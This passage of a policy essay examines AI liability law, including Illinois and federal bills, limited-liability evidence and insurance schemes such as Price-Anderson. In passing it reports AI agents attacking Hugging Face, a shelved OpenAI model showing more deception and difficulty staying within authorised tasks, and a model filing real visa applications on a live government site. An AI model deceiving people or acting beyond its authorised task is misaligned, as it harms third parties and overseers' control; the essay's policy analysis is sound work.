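The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, a safety law for the most advanced models that will require outside audits from 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims cannot sue over a breach of SB 315, but this restriction is much narrower than SB 3444's proposed bar on claims for the harm itself.

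### Easing penalties for firms that report

A firm may not disclose problems if it expects to be punished for them. On 12 November 2026, officials from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer, so that developers would report critical incidents. This account comes from an administration official who was not named because the meeting was private (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A month earlier, the task force had taken a harder line, warning developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

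Regulatory liability is a firm's liability to the agencies that enforce the rules. Limiting it would not stop a victim from suing, so the proposal differs from the kind of liability shield that Illinois considered. American aviation has long used a similar arrangement. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The reports reveal hazards that the regulator would otherwise learn about from a crash.

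For AI, the effect of leniency on reporting would depend largely on whether only firms that report receive it. If agencies were lenient with every developer for a year, keeping quiet would be as safe as reporting. A developer would also worry that its report might become evidence in a private lawsuit. The government could keep reports confidential, but then a victim might never learn whose agent had caused the damage.

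The administration has not been consistent on private liability either. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible for third parties' misuse of their tools and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. A limit on responsibility for misuse is easier to defend than the Illinois bill because it would leave a developer liable when its agent broke into a company without being told to, unless the law called such cases misuse by the user.

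### Bills that would make developers pay more

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to her news release (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability.

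Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking. It would make the developers and operators of agents criminally as well as civilly liable, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc reports that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities, so the bill ties liability to control. An earlier bill would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

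The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would combine liability with regulation, much as Shavell recommended. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so until then much of the pressure on developers would have to come from liability under existing law.

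It is uncertain how much liability can do to keep AI systems controllable. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for strengthening it. He told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human, yet nobody would be liable under current law. Because of that gap, new immunity would remove less deterrence than its critics fear, and developers need it less than they suggest.

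### Regulation and disclosure in practice

In 2026, American regulation was not yet strong enough to replace private lawsuits. Leading AI companies signed an accord with the administration in the autumn that endorses outside auditors and safety precautions. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that officials and companies agreed on 3 December to set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. Because the accord is not binding, missing a deadline carries no automatic penalty.

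Outsiders also have trouble judging the tests. In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes Senate talks on a stronger measure, a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe releases and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text when the talks became public in September.

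Disclosure has worked better, although slowly. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests in May and August. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The department processed none of the applications. This shows that a developer will sometimes disclose an embarrassing mistake while it can still be sued. The harm was small, however, and disclosure would be much more expensive for a firm that had caused a billion-dollar loss.

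### The model that OpenAI did not release

For people who trust reputation and customers to keep developers careful, the best recent example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had shown that the model was hard to control. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

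Customer demand could explain OpenAI's decision. Businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds their instructions, so the company's commercial interest coincided with the safety of third parties. But OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, a public interest group sued it in September, and senators were discussing a power to block releases. Releasing a model after it failed these tests would also have given a future plaintiff strong evidence of negligence. No court or legislature had shielded OpenAI from liability, so its decision cannot show what it would have done with a shield.

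Even under SB 3444, OpenAI might have had a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because releasing a system with known and serious control problems could be reckless and might breach the company's own protocol. The bill would have weakened incentives more where a developer had not looked hard enough for a problem, since failing to find one may be negligent without being reckless. The Astra decision is little evidence about such cases, because the tests had already found the fault.

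The law on OpenAI's liability changed little between the July break-in and September. But by then OpenAI had seen what its agents could do, and customers, plaintiffs and politicians were paying more attention. This suggests that a serious accident can improve control faster than a new liability rule can, though the accident also made the existing rules more threatening. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so holding back the earlier model delayed its next flagship by weeks. A model that needed another year of work would have been a harder test of whether concern for its reputation could stop OpenAI from releasing it.

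## What limited liability did to corporate care

No AI developer has yet had a shield like the one Illinois considered, so evidence on how a shield affects safety has to come from other businesses. The most common shield is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not have to pay its debts. Someone who buys $100 of shares in a chemical company loses at most $100, even if the company poisons a river and goes bankrupt owing $1 billion. Limited liability has protected American shareholders against injury claims for more than a century. This protection has occasionally changed for some owners but not others, which lets economists compare the two groups.

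### Why owners have a shield

Large companies raise money from thousands of people who have no part in running them. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) considered what these investors would do if they could lose everything they owned through a manager's mistake. An investor would have to watch the managers closely. She would also have to watch the other shareholders, because the less those shareholders owned, the more creditors would want from her. She would hold shares in very few companies, since each one could ruin her, whereas under limited liability spreading her money makes her safer. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, who had less to lose. Shares would therefore be harder to price and trade, and bad managers would have less reason to fear a takeover. Managers would also turn down promising but risky projects to avoid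 ruining their shareholders.

When a company cannot pay what it owes, someone else bears the loss. Easterbrook and Fischel see little problem if that is a bank, because the bank could have charged more interest, demanded a guarantee from the owners or refused the loan. A pedestrian hit by the company's van had no such choice. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that companies may take too many risks with people like the pedestrian, but they expect insurance to reduce the problem. A manager cannot spread her career across many companies the way a shareholder spreads his savings, so she wants the company to insure against a lawsuit that would bankrupt it. The insurer then charges more if the company takes more risks.

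Easterbrook and Fischel concede that this works less well for catastrophes. A company facing very large losses may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy than to buy insurance, and policies exclude the largest losses. They also treat the survival of limited liability as evidence that it works, since lenders could demand guarantees from the owners of large companies, as they commonly do with small ones. This is a fair inference about lenders, but it doesn't extend to a pedestrian, who can't negotiate a guarantee before being injured.

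### The case for making shareholders pay strangers

In 1991, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that there may be no good reason to apply limited liability to injuries to strangers, though they would keep it for debts to lenders. If a company could not pay its victims in full, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to her shares. In their example, a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company and two hoteliers with no money own the rest. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor would owe $10 million, whereas under the rule for partnerships she could owe the whole $200 million. Because the amount she owed would not depend on the hoteliers' wealth, she would have no need to watch them, which answers one of Easterbrook and Fischel's objections. But the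 victims would still be $190 million short, because the hoteliers could not pay their share.

Shareholders who could be held liable for an accident would try to sell their shares as soon as they heard of it. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when the victims sued or when the managers first knew that claims were very likely, whichever came first.

Hansmann and Kraakman were less confident than Easterbrook and Fischel that companies insure enough. About two thirds of the policies that the insurer Aetna sold to ordinary American businesses covered roughly $500,000 or less per accident. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted that their rule would close some small firms that could not afford adequate insurance. They regarded this as an advantage, since victims were in effect subsidising those firms.

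Hansmann and Kraakman argue that bankruptcies among large companies are a poor measure of how much harm goes uncompensated, so the problem could be serious even if injury claims rarely cause them. If a company worth $3 billion does $10 billion of damage, its victims can never collect more than $3 billion, and they may accept $2.5 billion to avoid a trial. The company then survives after paying for a quarter of the harm. Asbestos claims, however, had bankrupted eleven major companies by 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, put most of its value into a $1.7 billion fund for victims, which ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

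Other critics doubted that courts could collect the money. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander said it would be difficult to pursue shareholders in other American states, and Joseph Grundfest said the same of shareholders abroad. If shares in dangerous companies moved to investors whom American courts could not reach, the companies might be no safer. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that a parent company might similarly sell its most dangerous subsidiary to a buyer who owned little else.

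Companies were already reorganising to avoid claims. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous waste firms had put risky businesses into separate subsidiaries. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. This would protect Shell from liability for spills but give it less control over how its oil was transported. An AI developer might make a similar trade by letting an outside firm run its riskiest agents. Whether spills became more likely would depend on how careful the contractors were and how much they had to lose.

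### Parent companies and toxic waste

The best evidence that owners' liability affects safety comes from industrial pollution. Superfund, a 1980 federal law, makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. If the operator is a subsidiary that cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when it could. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, the parent was liable only if a court would pierce the corporate veil, that is, disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners.

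In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. It held that a parent is liable only if it operated the polluting plant itself or a court pierces the corporate veil. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting its general policies is not enough.

The decision strengthened the shield for parents in the regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They found that plants whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5–9% relative to the other plants in the five years after the decision. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%.

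Akey and Appel found no clear change in the plants' output or employment, but the plants made at least 15% fewer improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment to reduce waste. Changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping, did not decline. If AI developers behaved similarly, a developer with a new liability shield might keep up its written procedures but spend less on the engineering that makes a system controllable.

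Several checks suggest that the decision caused the increase. Akey and Appel compared plants that belonged to the same parent, so a change in the parent's overall performance cannot explain the result. Plants with no parent company gained nothing from *Bestfoods*, and their emissions did not rise. The increase was also concentrated among subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, as one would expect, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. It is hard to think of another event in 1998 that would explain this pattern.

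The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nearly 85% of the observations, each covering one chemical at one plant in one year, showed no ground emissions. The percentages therefore describe an average response on a logarithmic scale, and total tonnage may have changed by a different amount.

*Bestfoods* also only partly strengthened the shield. Solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for clean-ups, and another federal law regulated waste at working plants. An AI developer with complete immunity might cut its precautions much more than these companies did. It might instead cut them less, since customers are more likely to notice an agent that deletes their files than waste in a landfill.

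*Bestfoods* may have affected how much parents controlled their subsidiaries, as well as how much they spent. Where a parent had been liable because it had the power to control a subsidiary, leaving the subsidiary alone did not protect it. After the decision, a parent could usually avoid liability by staying away, but risked it by sending its own employee to run the plant's waste disposal. Akey and Appel's figures do not separate the effect of this incentive to stay away from that of lower liability in general.

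### Small firms and newly married bankers

A 1990 study by the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, which Hansmann and Kraakman summarise, found that between 1967 and 1980 new small firms appeared faster in hazardous American industries than general industrial trends would predict. One would expect this if large companies were moving dangerous work into firms with few assets to limit their liability. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that lawsuits might be a poor way to control hazardous industries. Hansmann and Kraakman thought it equally reasonable to blame limited liability, which made the strategy work.

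This evidence is much weaker than the pollution study's. Hazardous industries differ from others in many ways, and changes in technology or regulation could have favoured small firms in those years. Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Hansmann and Kraakman cite the study as showing that a very large proportion of the new firms existed mainly to avoid liability, but a count of new firms cannot establish that. The study also measured how industries organised themselves and did not measure how many people they injured.

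Nineteenth-century New England provides better evidence about the people who run a business. New marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect, because creditors could no longer take a wife's property to pay her husband's debts. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks between 1867 and 1880 by when their managers had married. Banks whose managers married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to recognise losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

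Few bankers would have timed their weddings to reduce their liability, so the comparison is fairly convincing. Bankers who married later were probably younger, and young bankers may take more risks anyway. But the effects were greatest for the bankers whose liability fell most, which age alone would not easily explain. The study is about financial risk, and most of a bank's creditors had chosen to deal with the bank. The study's main relevance to AI is that managers took more care when they could lose their own property.

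### Piercing the veil

Easterbrook and Fischel think veil-piercing decisions follow a rough pattern, though they compare piercing to lightning because it seems "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Nearly all successful cases involve companies with few shareholders, often a subsidiary with a single parent. They report that courts are more willing to pierce the veil for injured strangers than for lenders, who could have protected themselves. Courts are also more likely to do so if the owners misled creditors or put very little money into the company.

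A developer that put a dangerous agent into a subsidiary with few assets would therefore face some risk of veil piercing, but perhaps not much. Akey and Appel cite later research by Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts, who found that a lack of capital is rarely, if ever, enough on its own for a court to pierce the veil. Courts also look for fraud or a failure to keep the two companies separate. A parent can avoid both by being honest with creditors and keeping separate accounts, without making the agent any safer.

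The proportion of veil-piercing cases that claimants win is an imperfect guide to the odds a developer faces, because victims with hopeless cases seldom sue and owners with weak defences often settle. But the earlier cost model shows how much the odds matter. Suppose a subsidiary has assets of $300 million and its agent could do $1 billion of harm. The parent decides how much to spend on control, and it has enough money to pay the remaining $700 million if a court pierces the veil.

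| Chance that a court pierces the veil | Expected payment after an accident ($ million) | Spending on control ($ million) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 8.1 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 370 | 12.3 | 5.4% |
| 40% | 580 | 21.3 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 32.2 | 2% |

Even if courts pierced the veil four times out of ten, the probability of harm would be well above the 2% under full liability. Piercing is even less effective when the subsidiary has very little money. A subsidiary with assets of only $50 million would spend nothing on control unless the chance of piercing exceeded about 16%. The parent would also discount a judgment that might be ten years away, and its lawyers might persuade it that piercing was less likely than it really was.

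### An AI system as a subsidiary

If a legislature made an AI system a legal person and its developer supplied the money, the developer would be much like a parent company. Easterbrook and Fischel consider the case for limited liability weaker for parent companies than for individual investors. When a court makes a parent pay its subsidiary's liabilities, the parent's own shareholders still risk only what they invested, and they can still spread their savings over many companies and trade their shares at a single price. The same would be true if a developer had to pay its AI system's liabilities, so the usual reasons for limited liability do not justify a second shield between the developer and the system.

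But Easterbrook and Fischel do not think parent companies should always pay. Some taxi businesses put each cab in a separate company. If courts routinely made the whole fleet pay for one cab's accidents, an owner with only one cab would have lower costs than a fleet, and the industry might break up into small firms that carried less insurance. Strict liability for large AI developers could likewise shift some risky work to small ones. The growth of small firms in hazardous industries is a reason to take this risk seriously, although a law could also require small developers to carry insurance.

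Wagner's *Robot, Inc* (2019) places the debate over AI personhood in a longer history of liability law adapting to new machines, including railways and cars. He expects AI to unsettle the division of responsibility between a product's makers and its owners or users. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) argues that treating robots as separate legal entities would shield manufacturers and users much as limited liability shields shareholders, and warns that this would "destroy any incentives to take care".

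The warning probably goes too far. Polluters did not abandon all precautions after *Bestfoods*, and a developer with a complete shield would still want to keep its customers. But an AI system with its own legal status may have no human manager whom victims could sue, owners could dismiss or a court could imprison. A program also has no career to protect, so the prospect of bankruptcy might not deter it or lead it to buy insurance. The algorithmic corporation would at least have a named human owner, but that owner would not have to run it.

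Human managers are not always a safeguard either. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from companies whose executives gained more when the share price became more volatile. They warn that these companies also differed in other ways, so pay may not fully explain the rise. Whether replacing such a manager with a program would make a company more dangerous would depend on the program's objective and on whether anybody could correct it.

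Giving the AI system its own money is an expensive remedy. Easterbrook and Fischel explain that a minimum capital rule would fully protect victims only if every company set aside enough to cover its worst possible accident. A thousand AI systems that could each do $10 million of harm would need $10 billion in total, even if only five ever caused an accident. Insurance can cover the same risks with much less idle money. The Oxford post recommends compulsory insurance for robots over a compensation fund.

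### The cap that AI developers already have

Leading AI developers are companies, so limited liability already protects their shareholders. If a system built by an uninsured developer with $50 billion in assets causes $300 billion of harm, the victims can collect at most $50 billion, whether or not the law gives the system legal personality. A statutory cap on liability of $60 billion would not change what this developer could lose.

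Supporters of new shields, such as Senator Lummis's office, therefore overstate the danger to investors when they speak of unbounded legal risk. The existing cap is also a problem for opponents of new shields, because even if they defeated every one, the developer would still pay for only a sixth of this catastrophe. Immunity would be worse, because it would cut the developer's payment from $50 billion to nothing. The Illinois bill could have had that effect for a developer that met its conditions.

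The cap is lower for a start-up with $20 million. A large developer could get similar protection by putting a system in a subsidiary with that much money, as long as the subsidiary was responsible for the system and no court made the parent pay. Some harms also appear only after a company has closed. Hansmann and Kraakman note that American states commonly let victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, usually only for what those shareholders received from it.

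Limited liability also weakens the incentive to contain an accident that has already begun. Suppose the developer with $50 billion could install an emergency shutdown that would reduce the harm from $300 billion to $100 billion. The shutdown would spare other people $200 billion in harm, but the developer would lose all its assets either way, so the prospect of lawsuits would give it no reason to pay for the shutdown. If the shutdown could instead limit the harm to $10 billion, the developer would keep $40 billion and would have good reason to install it.

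## Insurance pools and whether they reward safety

A subsidiary with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if its agent does $1 billion of harm. If the law required it to buy $1 billion of insurance, victims could collect in full and the insurer would want to prevent the harm. Whether the developer would also want to prevent it depends on the policy's terms.

### What an insurer can do about a careless customer

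An insurer can charge careless customers more through experience rating or through risk-based pricing, which bases premiums on features that predict an accident before one has happened. In the earlier cost model, a premium that tracked the risk perfectly led the developer to spend $32.2 million on control, as much as under full liability. Real insurers know less about the risk, so they add other conditions.

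One is a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays. Suppose a fund charges every developer the same fee but leaves each to pay the first $300 million of a $1 billion accident. The developer then spends $8.1 million on control, as it would under a $300 million liability cap, but victims are compensated in full. With a deductible of $200 million or less, it spends nothing. Recourse, in which the fund pays the victim and then recovers the money from the developer, works similarly. If the fund recovers the whole sum half the time, a developer that can afford to pay expects to lose $500 million from an accident and spends $18.3 million on control.

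Insurers can also inspect firms and refuse to cover them. Refusal matters most where insurance is compulsory, because a firm that no insurer will accept has to close or change its practices.

A flat levy does not by itself reward safety. The compensation fund that the European Parliament suggested for robots could have been funded this way, and the American levy on vaccines does not vary with a maker's safety record.

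### Michigan's fuel tanks

The closest thing to an experiment on flat levies involved US petrol stations. Their underground steel tanks rust and leak into the groundwater, and cleaning up can cost more than a small station will ever earn. In the late 1980s, federal rules required owners to show they could pay for cleanups, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance per leak or by joining a state fund. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, and station owners complained, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged about $100 per tank a year and raised the rest of their money from a petrol tax.

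The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank and a rusting one. A fund could refuse to pay for a tank that broke the technical rules, but a federal official quoted in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) said that funds did not always use that power, because "assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice." Most people living near a leaking tank would probably agree with that priority, but it made the threat of refusing payment weak.

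By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged much more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's 2004 price list ranges from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10–20%. In 1997, two insurers quoted $3,800 and $5,610 for a set of three bare steel tanks from 1975, and a third declined to cover them. Deductibles started at $5,000 or $10,000. A double-walled tank cost at most $3,000 more than a single-walled one and saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

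| State | Who paid for leaks after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurers | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Flat-fee state fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Flat-fee state fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as new federal standards took effect, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

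They traced about half of Michigan's extra improvement to stations that stayed open throughout and the other half to stations that closed. Stations closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, but in Michigan the ones that closed had been the leakier ones. At stations that stayed open, the number of tanks over 20 years old held steady in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois.

An owner with private insurance has more reason to hide a leak, since reporting it raises the premium. But the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and buyers usually test the soil before they take over a station. A more serious doubt is that Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so catching up may explain part of the fall, although its overall rate ended slightly below that of Illinois. The switch also ended a subsidy, so some owners may have removed tanks because every tank now cost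 more to insure, whatever its condition. The study therefore measures the combined effect of higher prices, risk-based pricing, deductibles and refusals, not how much each contributed.

Private insurance did not replace state inspectors either. Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30–40% of their tanks a year during the 1990s, although R Street's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* describes compulsory tank insurance as an alternative to state inspection. Insurance can, however, reduce an inspector's work. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, point out that a regulator can confirm that a firm has a policy far more easily than that it maintains its equipment. A regulator of AI developers would have the same advantage, provided that somebody at the insurer understood the developers' systems.

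### Oil wells in Texas

Unlike the tank owners, who moved from a lenient insurer to a strict one, small oil and gas drillers in Texas often had no outside backing until the state required it. A driller is supposed to plug a well when it runs dry, but one that goes bankrupt first can leave the state with the well and the cost of plugging it. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every driller post a bond, a promise by a financial firm to pay if the driller does not. The bond's price depended on the driller's finances and safety history, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

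Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared drillers that already had a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one. He could do this because each driller had to comply with the law when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003, and the regulator had assigned the renewal months.

Among the smallest fifth of drilling firms, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. The figure for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Small firms that remained produced roughly 5% less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

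According to Boomhower's online appendix, departing drillers also abandoned fewer unplugged wells after the bond requirement, about three a month across the state, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by almost a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69%, or by 51% after adjusting for changes in neighbouring Louisiana. The blowout figure is weaker evidence than the others because the records cover the whole state and do not establish that newly bonded firms were responsible for the drop.

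For AI, the effect on which firms stay in the market may matter more than any improvement in how they behave. An insurance requirement would probably drive out some small developers, but it is unclear which ones. In Texas, the firms that left tended to have the worst environmental records. But the price of a bond also includes the cost of assessing the customer, which burdens small firms most, so some careful firms may have left too.

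A financial requirement also has to be large enough to cover the eventual cost. Plugging an oil or gas well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared bonds with the cost of plugging abandoned wells in 13 states and found that in 11 the bonds were too small to cover the average cost. Where the bond falls short, an owner can still avoid the remaining cost by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, show that low-revenue wells often pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells that change hands are less likely to end up plugged. An AI developer that had to monitor an ageing model for years might likewise sell it to a company that could not afford the monitoring.

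### Deaths at work

American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, and in return their workers generally cannot sue them. Safer employers still often pay less. A small firm pays a rate based on its industry's accident record. The larger the firm, the more its own record counts, and the very largest pay roughly what their own workers claim.

Michael Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on workplace deaths. The relationship between deaths and benefit levels suggested that more expensive claims made employers more careful, and that this outweighed any carelessness among workers who could expect compensation. They estimated that deaths would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. Viscusi later gave the figure as 27% in an article for Econlib.

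The estimate assumes that neither lawsuits nor higher wages would replace workers' compensation if it didn't exist. It therefore compares workers' compensation with employers paying injured workers nothing, which is close to what would happen under a full liability shield. It does not show that workers' compensation prevents more deaths than lawsuits would.

It also does not isolate the effect of experience rating, though comparing firms by size gives some evidence. If experience rating makes employers careful, generous benefits should raise injuries less in large firms, whose premiums depend more on their own claims. Figures for 25 manufacturing industries in the 1970s fit this prediction when they include every injury, but less clearly when they include only injuries that caused a lost workday. Experience rating probably does make employers more careful, but the effect is hard to measure.

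The size of workers' compensation premiums also strengthens the incentive for safety. Employers paid $26 billion in premiums in 2001, while the federal workplace safety agency imposed $149 million in penalties the following year. Econlib cites estimates that the agency's rules had cut injuries by at most 2–4%. A new AI developer, however, would be like a small employer. With no record of its own, it would pay the rate for its class, so being more careful than its rivals would save it little.

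### Reactors that insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents too large for one insurer. The owner of an American nuclear power station must buy the largest private policy available, which since 2024 has been $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays towards the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor plus 5% for legal costs, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the policy and the owners' payments together come to about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

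The private layer can reward safety, since the insurers inspect the plants. In the second layer, an owner with one reactor pays the same $158 million whether the accident happens at its own plant or at another, so this layer gives it as much reason to worry about other owners' plants as about its own. Its payment is about 1% of what victims receive from the layer, even when the accident is its own fault.

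Nuclear operators do police each other, and some people credit this mutual exposure for it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect other companies' plants and grades what they find. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the Institute, describes operators who were mainly afraid that one more accident would turn the public and the regulators against the whole industry. The timing favours that explanation, because in 1979 an owner stood to pay only $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, and Congress did not raise the sum to $63 million until 1988. Money may have helped to keep the inspections going, particularly as the industry's own mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, takes the Institute's grades into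 account in its premiums.

Cristian Trout applies the scheme to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and require them to insure against that liability. Nobody else would be liable, so deployers would have a complete shield. He expects insurers to study how disasters might happen, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter rules, because they cannot wait for a long record of catastrophes before setting prices. In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposes that the government cover risks no private insurer could carry and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers. A risk-based fee is better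 for safety than the flat charge in Price-Anderson's second layer.

Developers who pooled their liability would need inspectors and a way to punish cheats, as the utilities did. In the cost model, suppose five developers share the $1 billion cost of any accident equally. Each would lose $200 million per accident, which is too little to make it spend anything on control. Each system therefore keeps its 10% chance of an accident, and each developer expects to pay $100 million for accidents across all five systems. If every developer spent $32.2 million on control, each would expect to pay only $20 million for accidents and would be about $48 million better off overall. But any one of them could then save $32.2 million by spending nothing on control, and its expected payments would rise by only $16 million. Five developers could monitor each other more easily than the owners of 95 reactors can,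 but they also compete much more fiercely than utilities that served separate territories, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their work.

### When the insurer pays first

Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The manufacturer remains exposed to liability because the insurer can then claim the money from whoever would have been liable to the victim, which may be the manufacturer. If owners alter the software or neglect an update that they should have known was critical to safety, the insurer may refuse their own claims or recover from them what it paid to others.

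An insurer is a greater threat to a manufacturer than most victims are. Suppose one model of car causes 40 similar crashes that cost £25,000 each. No single victim could sensibly pay experts to examine the software, but an insurer that covers all 40 has £1 million at stake and can see the pattern. If it can't win in court, it can still charge more to insure that model, which makes the car harder to sell.

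To succeed in its claim, though, the insurer still has to prove negligence or a defect. Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and follows a European directive that the EU has now replaced. Where such claims fail, the insurer bears the cost and passes it on to every owner through premiums. The rule is also new, and the government planned to have its full licensing system for self-driving cars running in the second half of 2027, so there are not yet enough claims to show how often insurers recover.

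A similar rule would suit AI agents fairly well. If a wholesaler's AI agent wrecked a supplier's network, the wholesaler's insurer would pay the supplier and then try to recover the money from the developer. The wholesaler's contractual promise not to blame the developer would give the developer little protection, because the insurer would be relying on the supplier's rights.

### Can anyone price a loss of control?

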